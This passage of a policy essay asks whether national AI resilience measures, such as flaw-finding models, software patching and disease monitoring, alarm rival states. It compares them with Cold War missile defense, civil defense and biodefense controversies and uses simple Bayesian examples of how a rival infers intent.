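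The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) acknowledged in an October update that it is unsettled whether such models help attackers or defenders more. An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. But an attacker usually has to complete several steps, and a defender can detect the attack at any of them. If an attack takes five steps and the defender has a 30 percent chance of noticing each one, about 17 percent of attacks succeed. Raising the chance of detection to 50 percent cuts that to about 3 percent.

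Those figures are for one attempt. If AI lets the attacker make ten independent attempts at the same price, and each has a 17 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 80 percent. The defender may also be slower to adopt the new tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools but have no standard way to test AI for reliability, whereas attackers can tolerate frequent failures.

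In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) examined how AI would change nine published arguments that cyber conflict favors the attacker and nine that it favors the defender. He found no single answer for the whole field. A large bank with round-the-clock security staff and a small clinic with none are both defenders, and AI could easily help one and hurt the other. In Jervis's terms, flaw-finding models belong in the top row of his table, where offense and defense can't be distinguished, but nobody can yet say which of the two they favor.

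A rival can infer little about who will attack with a model from who makes it. In November 2025 the private company Anthropic reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion, and it attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Military projects, meanwhile, can be open to rivals. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and a civilian health-research agency that wanted safer hospitals ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final, the AI entrants found 77 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software, and some that nobody had planted. DARPA had the finalists publish their systems for anyone to inspect and use, so a rival could learn more about this military project than about most commercial ones.

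### Restricted access, seen from Beijing

AI companies have a good reason to give their strongest hacking models to vetted organizations first. Early access lets defenders repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. Criminals will buy the model if a company sells it to everyone, and blocking every request that touches on hacking also blocks the people who protect hospitals.

A country without access to a powerful AI model knows that its rival has it, but has even less chance to find out what it does. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reported in August 2026, citing unnamed sources, that officials in Beijing thought models like Mythos could become offensive weapons and wondered why Anthropic was denying China the model for normal purposes. Private ownership did not reassure them much. Wu Xinbo, director of the Center for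 American Studies at Fudan University, connected the worry to a broader fear that American AI companies could collect customers' data and pass it to their government or armed forces.

The American government gave them some reason to treat these models as more than ordinary products. In June 2026 it cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend exports of a less powerful version of Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

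The fullest public reaction by an official is the September article by Chen Yixin, the state security minister, in the journal of China's internet regulator. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, noted that Chen gave no example of an attack. In longer extracts published in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, Chen said that flaws had become an industrial product and that attack and defense had entered a fully automatic stage that pits AI against AI. He also named a separate danger, accusing certain countries of using export blacklists, technology controls and closed-source AI to hold others back in the name of national security. This is the closest he came to criticizing restricted access, and he did not mention Project Glasswing in those passages.

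The Foreign Ministry made a similar complaint that month, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesman condemning "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". These complaints are about chips and containment.

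Chen proposed monitoring risks, closing flaws promptly and publishing regular guidance for companies and government departments. These are ordinary resilience measures. But his ministry is also China's main civilian intelligence service, and American prosecutors have charged hackers with working for it. An American planner might reasonably worry that the ministry would also use a list of flaws for hacking.

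American companies have already questioned whether a Chinese defense run by a civilian ministry is harmless. Since September 2021, software makers in China have had to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rule has a defensive purpose, since the ministry can warn people about the flaws. But in 2022 Microsoft said that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws and that the reporting rule was probably part of the reason. The American government also has a formal procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for spying. It kept one in Microsoft Windows for years. Thieves eventually published the National Security Agency's tool for exploiting it, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool to cripple computers in British hospitals, two months after Microsoft had released a fix.

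Zhou Hongyi's security company, 360, has copied the American arrangement. In June 2026 he offered its flaw-finding tools first to selected Chinese makers of chips and operating systems and to operators of critical infrastructure. IT168's *周鸿祎ISC宣布打造中国版Mythos，360联手信创巨头发起“磐石之盾”安全协作计划* (2026) reports his argument that the Americans were using Mythos to protect their infrastructure, so China needed its own way to find and patch its flaws first. But according to AsiaOne, he also described such AI on the same occasion as a national asset for defending infrastructure and for gaining an offensive advantage.

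Zhou's figures show how little an outsider can check. His company said its tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3 percent. The rest might be false alarms, real flaws awaiting repair, or flaws that somebody is saving for later use. An American analyst can't tell which, and a Chinese analyst has the same difficulty with the "thousands" of serious flaws that Anthropic said Mythos had found. Both can count the fixes that software makers publish, but not the flaws that someone decided not to report.

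Shared software eases the problem a little, because a repair to FFmpeg or a common web browser protects everyone who installs it, in China as well as the United States. Such repairs do not help with software that only one country uses, which is why Chinese makers of operating systems were among the first to join 360's scheme.

### Breaking in to defend

Ben Buchanan's 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* describes a more serious kind of confusion, which arises when a government breaks into foreign hackers' computers to protect its own networks. It does this because those computers are the best place to learn how the hackers work and what they plan next. In one of Buchanan's examples, the National Security Agency got into the machines used by a group of Chinese military hackers, studied their methods and targets, and used what it learned to protect American networks.

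The victim of such an intrusion can see that a rival is inside an important system but cannot tell whether the rival is collecting warnings or preparing to shut the system down in a war. The two purposes call for many of the same actions, especially early on, so Buchanan thought the usual ways of softening the security dilemma worked poorly here. A cautious government assumes the worse purpose and may break into its rival's networks in return.

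Lohn likewise lists the authority to penetrate rival networks among national governments' contributions to cyber defense, along with setting standards and sharing information. Few other defenders have that authority, and a hospital that hacked a foreign ministry to learn about threats would be breaking the law.

Buchanan's case therefore gives the argument from civilian ownership some support, since the activity that alarmed rivals belonged to intelligence agencies, and hospitals and utilities don't do it. But where the work is done explains the difference better than who owns the defense. A hospital protects itself on its own computers, without entering a rival's networks. If an American security company broke into Chinese networks for its clients, its private ownership would do little to reassure Beijing. And a hospital that blocks an attack thanks to an intelligence agency's warning may,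 without knowing it, be benefiting from an intrusion abroad.

### The germ factory in Nevada

On September 4, 2001, the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had spent several years secretly researching defenses against germ weapons. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy, to learn whether terrorists could do the same and whether anybody would notice. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered, to see whether the American vaccine would stop it.

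All of this had a defensive purpose, and officials said it was legal. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention permits work with dangerous microbes for protective purposes, so whether a project breaks the treaty depends largely on its purpose. An outsider who saw a bomblet and a germ factory would have to take the builder's word for why they were made. Two months earlier, the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention.

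Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel soon argued in "Biodefense Crossing the Line" that some of this work went further than the treaty allowed. They were hard to dismiss as naive, since Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty and Spertzel had searched for biological weapons in Iraq for the United Nations. Their opponents reasonably answered that a vaccine may not work if nobody has tested it against the enemy's strain, and that it would be foolish to wait for an attack to find out.

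The dispute continued under civilian control. After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, Congress gave much more money to biodefense, most of it to civilian health agencies. The new Department of Homeland Security, also civilian, planned a laboratory to study threats. In 2004 an official's presentation listed growing, modifying, packaging and dispersing dangerous agents among the laboratory's tasks, and arms-control experts were as worried as they had been about the Pentagon's projects.

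Civilian ownership may even have made checking harder. One American objection to the inspections was that they could expose drug companies' trade secrets. Soviet missile silos had no commercial owners to object, and satellites could photograph them. A private laboratory or AI company has secrets to keep from competitors as well as foreign rivals, so it can refuse an inspector for innocent commercial reasons.

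The Soviet Union had given other countries reason to distrust a civilian label. Biopreparat, which it set up in the 1970s as a civilian organization making drugs and vaccines, secretly ran much of the largest germ-weapons program in history. Some of its plants did make medicines. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding a similar program. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991.

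Russia made the accusation again in 2022, long after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it claimed that disease laboratories in Ukraine were part of a weapons program. Health and veterinary authorities ran the laboratories with some American military funding. The UN's disarmament chief said the UN knew of no such program, and the Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation. Moscow was trying to justify an invasion, so its alarm may not have been sincere. But pathogen monitoring is among the most benign kinds of laboratory work, and neither its purpose nor its civilian staff protected it from the charge.

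### Where the money goes

The natural reply is that these cases are unusual, and that most spending on resilience goes to things nobody could use in an attack. American spending broadly fits this claim. The 2021 infrastructure law set aside about $10.5 billion to strengthen the power grid and $1 billion, over four years, for the cybersecurity of state and local governments. The national stockpile of vaccines, medicines and medical equipment gets roughly $1 billion a year. DARPA's competition for AI that finds software flaws, by contrast, offered about $30 million in prizes, and UPGRADE, a federal program to automate the patching of hospital equipment, began with a little over $50 million. Even if all the money for those two counted as dual-use, it would be less than 1 percent of the total for these five programs.

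The comparison understates the share of money going to dual-use tools because it leaves out private spending on AI. Anthropic did not need a government resilience program to build Mythos. AI companies spend billions of dollars on general models, which get better at finding flaws as they get better at writing code, and including even part of that spending would make the dual-use share much larger. The totals also exclude secret budgets, which would include the cost of Buchanan's intrusions. Much of the grid money was meant for storms and wildfires, so counting it as AI resilience is generous, although a grid that recovers quickly from a storm should also recover more quickly from a hack.

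Shares of spending are in any case a poor guide to how alarmed a rival will be. A Chinese planner who believes that an American model could shut down his country's power grid won't be reassured to learn that the Americans spent a hundred times as much on electrical transformers. The figures are more useful to a government deciding what to do first. It can buy transformers, stock vaccines and pay small hospitals to install software patches without giving any rival a plausible reason to respond, and save its reassurances for the few projects that need them.

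UPGRADE pays for software that combines harmless and worrying functions. The software builds a virtual copy of a hospital's equipment, searches the copy for flaws, and then writes and installs the corrections. A foreign hospital could safely welcome nearly all of this, but a foreign intelligence service would also want the search. The researchers could make the search less alarming by telling the manufacturer about every flaw they find, wherever the equipment is sold, so that a pump in a Chinese hospital is corrected at the same time as one in Ohio.

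## Whether usefulness in peacetime shows peaceful intent

A missile interceptor is useful only when someone fires a missile, whereas a hospital's patched software is useful whenever criminals try to break in, and a disease monitor is useful every flu season. If a peaceful country would buy such software and monitors anyway, a rival has little reason to see them as a threat.

The losses they address are large. A free patch would have stopped the WannaCry attack of 2017, which the British government later estimated had cost the health service £92 million. In February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to enter Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, through a login page that did not require a second proof of identity. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put the cost that year at about $3 billion. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, estimated that a 2025 attack that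 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about £1.9 billion. Most of the $16.6 billion in internet crime losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024 came from investment scams and faked business emails, which patches don't stop.

The benefits of disease monitoring are harder to measure. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If earlier warning had reduced that by a tenth of one percent, it would have saved $16 billion. Jackson calls such measures "dual-use protections", because better defenses against AI-assisted germ attacks also help with natural diseases, even if the attacks never come.

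### What a rival learns from a purchase

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival government has hostile plans, and then sees it building mass shelters. How much more worried he should be depends on how much more likely hostile governments are to build shelters than peaceful ones are.

Suppose 80 percent of hostile governments would build shelters, compared with 20 percent of peaceful ones, and a planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a particular government is hostile. Out of 100 such governments, 16 of the 20 hostile ones and 16 of the 80 peaceful ones would build shelters. Half of the builders would be hostile, so seeing this government build shelters should raise the planner's belief that it is hostile from 20 to 50 percent.

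Now suppose he sees the rival patching its software, which 95 percent of hostile governments and 90 percent of peaceful ones would do. Of the same 100 governments, 19 hostile and 72 peaceful ones would patch. The hostile share is 19 out of 91, or about 21 percent, so he has learned almost nothing.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. If *p* is the planner's initial probability that the rival is hostile, *h* the share of hostile governments that take the step and *q* the share of peaceful ones that do, his new probability once the rival takes the step is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*q*). The rule also applies if the rival does not take the step.

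| What the planner sees | Hostile governments that would do this | Peaceful governments that would do this | Belief in hostile plans afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass shelters | 80 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| No mass shelters | 20 percent | 80 percent | 6 percent |
| Patched software | 95 percent | 90 percent | 21 percent |
| Unpatched software | 5 percent | 10 percent | 11 percent |

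Patching doesn't make the rival look peaceful, however. A planner who thought there was a one-in-five chance that the rival was hostile still thinks so. Usefulness in peacetime stops a purchase from counting as evidence of hostility, but to prove its good intentions, a government has to do something a hostile one would be unwilling to do, such as giving up weapons.

The percentages are invented, but a planner could roughly estimate the real ones by looking at countries that threaten nobody. New Zealand's hospitals, for example, patch their software. Shelters are also common in some peaceful countries, such as Switzerland and Finland. If 70 percent of peaceful governments built them, seeing shelters would raise the planner's belief only to 22 percent. A superpower's shelters were suspicious partly because so few of its peaceful neighbors had them on that scale.

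The amount and timing of a purchase can still be evidence of intent. Suppose a government disconnects all its banks and power companies from foreign networks within a month. If 30 percent of hostile governments and only 3 percent of peaceful ones would do that at some point, the planner's estimate of the chance that this government is hostile should rise from 20 to about 71 percent. Each step might have a sensible civilian purpose, but few governments would take them all so quickly unless they expected a fight.

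A planner can also go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. Ten measures as innocent as patching would together raise his belief to 30 percent if he treated each as a separate clue, but they usually aren't separate. A government whose hospitals have just been hacked is likely to improve security at its banks and water systems too, whatever it thinks of its neighbors.

### Fallout shelters and tornadoes

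American civil defense agencies and drills also had a secondary peacetime purpose in responding to floods, fires and hurricanes (Roberts, 2014, *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era*). Officials called using them for both nuclear attacks and natural disasters "dual use".

Dual use became federal policy while shelters were losing support. According to Blanchard (1986), in *American Civil Defense 1945-1984*, John Davis, who ran civil defense under President Nixon, asked Congress for $73.8 million in 1970, the lowest request it had ever received for the program. Davis began looking for a larger role in local disasters. Nixon's National Security Council endorsed the idea, and in May 1972 a new Defense Civil Preparedness Agency took over the work. One of its first decisions was to put off marking and stocking shelters until a crisis.

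Three weeks later Nixon signed the ABM Treaty. The treaty did not limit shelters, but Blanchard thought it was probably the main reason for the change, because even a modest shelter program would have seemed out of place beside an agreement that left both populations exposed. He inferred this largely from the timing. If he was right, the government emphasized tornadoes and floods partly because it had stopped seriously trying to protect people from nuclear war.

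The policy ended in late 1975, when the White House budget office decided that civil defense had drifted too far toward peacetime disasters, which it considered the states' job, and restricted the next year's federal aid to preparing for attack. State and local officials, who regularly dealt with disasters such as floods, pressed for a single agency that would handle both disasters and attack. They got one in 1979, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

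Congress wrote dual use into the civil defense law in December 1981. States could spend civil defense money on natural disasters, but only in a way that is "consistent with, contributes to, and does not detract from" preparing for an attack. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of Civil Defense Personnel, Materials, and Facilities for Natural Disaster Purposes* (1982), a state could use its federally funded emergency center during a hurricane, and could lend its federally paid planners to the relief effort for 15 days before it needed FEMA's approval. But it would get no money unless it also had substantial projects to prepare for an attack and could report progress on them.

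The regulation defined an attack to include sabotage and germ weapons. According to *The Civil Defense Legacy* (2010), however, officials read the word "nuclear" into the law anyway, and little changed in the guidance they gave the states. (The regulation was still on the books in July 2026, more than thirty years after Congress repealed the civil defense law.)

The new law did little to soften the critics. A few months after it passed, the Reagan administration asked for $252 million as the first installment of a seven-year, $4.2 billion program. Opponents called the program part of a strategy for fighting a nuclear war and said it would "make nuclear troops out of the citizenry". Congress appropriated $147.8 million.

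FEMA tried again the next year with a plan for every kind of emergency, from tornadoes and chemical spills to nuclear attack. Its surveyors would look for buildings that could withstand hurricanes as well as fallout, and its planners would help towns prepare to evacuate for any of these dangers. Blanchard, who worked at FEMA, considered the changes substantive. The chairmen of two House subcommittees thought FEMA had changed the words and names but little else. The Senate Armed Services Committee, by contrast, warned FEMA not to spend the money on anything incompatible with preparing for nuclear attack. FEMA asked for $253 million and got $169 million. In 1984 GAO, Congress's auditing office, still found too little money for civil defense and little interest in it at any level of government.

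The suspicion arose partly from the law itself. Congress had made natural disasters the secondary purpose and refused to pay for them unless the states also prepared for an attack. The program therefore had to include things that a country worried only about tornadoes wouldn't buy, and a Soviet planner would have noticed those parts. Carter's 1978 directive on civil defense, which Reagan's administration endorsed, gave the Soviets further reason for suspicion. It made civil defense part of the country's strategic posture, and dealing with natural disasters was only one of its aims, alongside deterrence and resisting Soviet pressure in a crisis.

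These critics were Americans, and many objected to civil defense because they thought it useless as well as dangerous. Their reaction is only indirect evidence of how Moscow saw civil defense. A Soviet planner probably cared less about the program's use in hurricanes than about how many Americans it could evacuate from cities.

The House Armed Services Committee made the best case for dual use in May 1991. It pointed out that a Soviet warhead, a terrorist's crude bomb or a melting reactor could expose a person to the same dose of radiation, so officials should prepare for the consequences whatever the cause. In March 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered civil defense to support planning for all hazards, although his directive still said it could contribute to deterrence. Congress made the all-hazards approach mandatory in 1993. A year later it repealed the old civil defense law and moved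 what was left into general disaster law, which the U.S. Code (1994) describes as a preparedness system "for all hazards". By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, so it is hard to tell whether the new purpose would have reassured anyone during the Cold War.

AI resilience mostly puts peacetime needs first. A hospital patches its software because criminals keep attacking hospitals, and it would do so even if no foreign army existed. Peacetime use is therefore a much more convincing justification than it was for shelters. But some people want to combine peacetime and wartime protection again. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), by the retired Army officer George Franco in Small Wars Journal, calls for a new civil defense against natural disasters, AI-enabled cyberattacks and other crises. It cites Sweden and Taiwan, which prepare their citizens for war, as models.

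Most of what Franco wants is harmless. He would give households incentives to buy generators, batteries and emergency food, and train volunteers in first aid. He thinks the operators of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast, may have failed to plan properly for running it by hand before hackers struck in 2021. A pipeline company has good commercial reasons to fix that. Calling the work civil defense would make an ordinary business precaution look more like preparation for war, and might not bring in money. Blanchard recounted that Congress approved less than $32 million of the $403 million that the new federal civil defense agency first requested in 1951.

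### Worrying about what a defense can do

The example of the 100 governments is only about intentions, but McNamara's planners assumed the worst about the defenses around Moscow because of what those defenses could do. Such planners would worry about a well-protected rival even if they had learned nothing new about its plans.

The planner might multiply the chance that the rival is hostile by the harm it would do if it were. Suppose a hostile rival would do his country 50 units of harm today. At a 20 percent chance of hostility, the expected harm is 10. Now the rival patches its software so thoroughly that it fears retaliation less, and if hostile it would risk doing 60 units of harm. The planner raises his estimate of the chance of hostility only to about 21 percent, but the expected harm rises to about 12.5. If only his estimate had changed, the expected harm would have risen to about 10.4,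 so most of the increase comes from the greater harm a hostile rival would now risk doing.

Peacetime usefulness can make this worse, because a defense in daily use is more likely to work. McNamara complained that nobody could test Nike-X against a large attack, and the CIA found no evidence that any big Soviet city had practiced evacuating. By contrast, criminals test a bank's defenses every day. A planner has less reason to doubt the defenses of a bank that has survived ten years of attacks than to doubt Soviet shelters.

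Intentions can also change faster than capabilities. An aggressive government may replace a peaceful one and inherit the country's defenses. Patched software is less worrying in this respect than a concrete shelter, because people keep discovering new flaws in software, and a country that stopped installing patches would soon be vulnerable again. A shelter can still keep out fallout after decades of neglect.

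This doesn't show that patching is alarming in practice, because the extra 10 units of harm were an assumption and a rival with nuclear weapons can retaliate in ways that patches don't affect. But the planner's reason not to worry would be that the patches change little in a war, since their usefulness in peacetime would not be enough.

### Falling behind a more resilient country

A rival might also dislike a country's resilience because it is so useful in peacetime. Jackson scored countries by their gains from AI minus their losses, and used a simple model to show how a small difference in losses could decide the contest.

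In the model, one country develops advanced AI first and starts receiving its benefits and bearing its costs. The other gets the technology later but has costs 5 percent lower. Jackson graphed the results for a world where AI's benefits slightly exceed its costs and for one where they fall slightly short. In both cases the latecomer eventually does better.

His graphs are notional. As a numerical example, suppose AI brings each country 100 units of benefit a year and the leader has a two-year head start.

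| Leader's yearly costs from AI | Leader's yearly net gain | Latecomer's yearly net gain | When the latecomer's total overtakes the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 362 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 42 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about six and a half years |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | At once, because the leader is losing money |

The 5 percent edge matters much only when AI's costs are nearly as large as its benefits. In the first row, the latecomer would have to wait centuries. Jackson recognized that resilience matters less when AI does little damage, and he thought the costs of AI incidents so far had been fairly modest, so the world currently looks more like the first row than the third.

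For simplicity, he also assumed that neither country's costs change, though a leading country that saw a rival catching up would probably copy its precautions. On the other hand, his model leaves out the leading country's debts. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to develop advanced AI, and a country that adopted the technology later might have far less to repay.

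A rival that believed Jackson might resent a competitor that was pulling ahead and also worry about how it would use the money. Jackson gave it some reason to worry, since he expected resilience to help countries compete for military as well as economic power. He wrote that countries could gain a real advantage by protecting themselves against AI accidents in competing nations. A suspicious official could read that as a plan to survive a disaster that ruined everybody else.

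Yet the same argument makes a country's purchases weaker evidence of its intent. If resilience makes a country richer, peaceful and hostile governments both have even more reason to buy it, and the two percentages in the earlier example move closer together. The rival would then worry mainly about losing an economic competition.

Governments don't yet seem to see resilience as Jackson does. He found that America's 2025 AI plan and China's latest five-year plan both discuss managing AI's risks, but neither treats this as a source of national advantage. If he succeeds in changing that, officials may spend more on resilience and also watch each other's spending more closely.

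### Why nobody could ask a country to stop patching

In 1972 the superpowers could deal with the interceptor problem by limiting interceptors. They could tolerate this because interceptors gave no everyday protection. An American city without them was no more exposed to burglary, floods or disease, and the Soviets had accepted the same limit.

A limit on patching would do harm every day. Suppose Beijing complained that American hospitals were becoming too hard to hack, and Washington agreed to leave a fifth of them unpatched. Chinese intelligence could then get into those hospitals, as both governments meant, but so could any criminal who found them. No president could defend that agreement after the first ransomware attack, and the Chinese government couldn't defend the same agreement to its own hospitals.

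Such a treaty would also be hard to write. Negotiators could count interceptors and radars and check the numbers by satellite, but patches have no natural unit. One may fix a spelling mistake and another may close a security hole in half the world's servers, and a company may install both overnight. Countries also share much of their software, so a limit on repairs to Windows in Ohio would have to exempt identical repairs in Shanghai. The first violation would probably be routine maintenance, such as a hospital technician installing an update.

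So if ordinary resilience did alarm a rival, the Cold War's main remedy would be unavailable. Governments could still bargain over the few defenses that resemble interceptors, or over the means of attack. For example, they could agree to report dangerous software flaws to the manufacturer instead of saving them for attacks, although compliance would be difficult to check.

Governments have already taken a step toward encouraging cyber defenses rather than limiting them. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations on voluntary rules for behavior in cyberspace. Two of the rules were that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime and that every state should take appropriate measures to protect its own.

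## Whether defending against criminals and accidents reassures rival states

Rival states might see no threat in defenses against criminals and accidents. Hospitals patch their software to keep out ransomware gangs, for example, and health agencies watch for outbreaks that may begin with a laboratory accident. But American presidents made the same argument for missile defense, saying that it would stop accidental launches and attacks by small enemies, and that the other great powers had nothing to fear.

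### A thin shield against China

Sentinel, the light missile defense that McNamara announced in September 1967, was meant to guard the United States against China and against a missile launched by accident. China had tested its first hydrogen bomb three months earlier but had no missile that could reach the United States. According to *$5 Billion 'Thin' Plan Approved*, a press report on the speech, McNamara reasoned that a Chinese attack would be "insane and suicidal" but that American planners had to allow for irrational behavior.

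Six weeks before the speech, Rostow told President Johnson that the "Chinese-oriented" system could also protect American missile silos from Soviet attack "to a significant degree" (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, 1967). McNamara publicly mentioned this as an added benefit. By Schelling's reasoning, protecting silos should not have alarmed Moscow, but this second use showed that the equipment could work against more than one enemy.

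McNamara himself doubted that Sentinel would stay small. *The Wrong Race* (1967), a newspaper editorial, quotes his warning that "pressures will develop to expand it" into a heavy system aimed at the Soviets. According to a State Department history, the planners' "thin" options covered 15 or 25 cities and their "thick" ones 25 or 50, so a 25-city defense could count as either. The planners also expected people in unprotected cities to demand the same protection.

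Moscow's first reaction was fairly mild. In June 1968, three days after the Senate refused to delay Sentinel, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive missiles and missile defenses. Some of Sentinel's supporters had hoped for this. Time's *Defense The Missing Card* quoted a RAND expert who thought the decision to deploy Sentinel was more diplomatic than defensive, because it gave Washington something to bargain with. The timing fits his view, although the Soviets may have wanted to freeze the numbers because they were catching up in offensive missiles. Chinese propaganda already accused the two superpowers of ganging up on China, and an American system advertised as anti-Chinese did nothing to weaken the charge.

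Sentinel was less well received at home. Residents of Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs. Hubert Humphrey, who had been Johnson's vice president when the administration approved the system, came out against it in February 1969. In *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System* (1969), he argued that it would probably disrupt the nuclear balance.

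In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment but put its first sites beside missile silos in Montana and North Dakota. He acknowledged that a heavy defense of cities might look to the Soviets like preparation for an attack. But the full plan's 12 sites would together give the whole country some protection against a Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

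David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, explained to the National Security Council that month why Safeguard needed so many sites. According to the minutes in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXIV*, he said the government could defend only its command posts or only its missiles, but it would then have "no capability against China unless we have complete area defense". An enemy with ten missiles can aim them at any ten cities, so a defense against it has to cover the whole country. But Soviet planners had most reason to fear nationwide coverage, because it required a network of large radars to which the Americans could later add more interceptors.

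Nixon's account of the purpose also varied. His written statement listed protecting American missiles from a Soviet attack first and defending against China second, but he told reporters about China first. Both purposes were real, but a foreign government that heard both versions could wonder which mattered more.

The plan soon began to grow, as McNamara had predicted. Kissinger (1970), in *FY 71 Safeguard ABM Deployment Decision*, reported that Packard wanted approval for the whole second phase. The Defense Department proposed to build two more sites immediately, one at a missile field in Missouri and one in the Northwest, and to start planning three others, including one in Washington, D.C. Congress refused to pay for nationwide coverage and funded only defenses at missile fields.

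At Glassboro in 1967, Kosygin rejected McNamara's case against missile defenses. But when arms talks opened in November 1969, Soviet negotiators made missile defense their main concern, and a year later they proposed an agreement that would have limited nothing else. One plausible reason they changed their minds is that the Americans had begun to build a defense of their own.

### Why the same interceptors suit two purposes

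The earlier example of two states with 1,000 warheads each shows why Moscow could doubt the American explanation without thinking that Nixon was lying. Suppose state A truthfully says that its 80 interceptors are meant to stop warheads from a third state, C, which has 60. They would stop all 60. But if A struck B first, B would have only 100 warheads left, and the same interceptors would stop 80 of them.

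If state A builds a defense against C's small arsenal, that defense could also stop what remains of rival B's large arsenal after a first strike by A. Even if A proved to B that C is dangerous and that the defense is meant for C, too few of B's warheads would survive a first strike to deter one.

A could avoid the problem by building fewer interceptors. B needs 50 of its 100 remaining warheads to arrive, so A can have up to 50 interceptors without weakening B's deterrent.

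| C's warheads | Interceptors A needs to stop them all | B's warheads that reach A after A strikes first | Does B still deter A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 80 | Yes |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | Just |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | No |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | No |

A defense against a small enemy, C, reassures a rival, B, only if C's arsenal is much smaller than B's. If C has 20 warheads, B can believe that the defense is meant for C and that it will not hurt B. If C has 80, the defense may still be meant for C, but it will also hurt B.

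### Leaving the treaty over smaller threats

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left in June 2002. He said the treaty kept his government from protecting Americans against missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue states", a term his officials usually applied to North Korea, Iran and Iraq. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that could hit long-range missiles.

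These were too few to trouble Russia much. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten his country's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never taken effect. The longer-term reaction was stronger. In 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed underwater drone and a warhead that glides and maneuvers on its way to the target, and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. Nobody can say how many Russia would have built anyway.

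China's position was different and resembled the bottom rows of the table, because in 2002 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. Analysts often assume that American commanders would fire about four interceptors at each incoming warhead, so 44 interceptors would be enough for 11 warheads, not all 20. But if an American first strike destroyed 90 percent of the Chinese missiles, the defense could easily handle the remaining two.

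Beijing objected at the time and has since built a much larger force. By the Pentagon's count it now has more than 600 warheads, and it has dug more than 300 new missile silos. American missile defense is probably one of several causes of this growth, and specialists disagree about how much it mattered.

Bush's explanation turned out largely accurate. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, and nobody in Washington seriously thought 44 interceptors could stop a full Russian attack. But even an honest explanation can fail to reassure a rival that is worried about something else.

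The United States stopped relying on that explanation in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered a far larger missile defense to protect the country from "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries as well as rogue states. The plan, soon known as Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost $175 billion and promised to finish it in about three years, a schedule many engineers doubted.

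Russia and China issued a joint statement that month calling Golden Dome deeply destabilizing, and China's foreign ministry urged the United States to give it up. The Kremlin's spokesman, however, called it a sovereign American matter. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the limits of New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired, but he warned that American interceptors in space could undo the offer. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement. That month, while Trump was linking Golden Dome to his wish to acquire Greenland, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, threatened military countermeasures if the United States used the island for weapons aimed at Russia.

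Russian leaders were less worried about a small missile defense system in 2001 than about a large one in 2025. The difference in size explains this at least as well as the change in stated purpose does. Chinese officials objected both times, and even the small system was large relative to the 20 long-range missiles China had then.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The case for AI resilience has one clear advantage over the case for Sentinel, because the harm it addresses has already happened. China did not test an intercontinental missile over its full range until 1980, 13 years after McNamara's speech, whereas criminals are using AI now. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its model to break into at least 17 organizations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and demand money from them.

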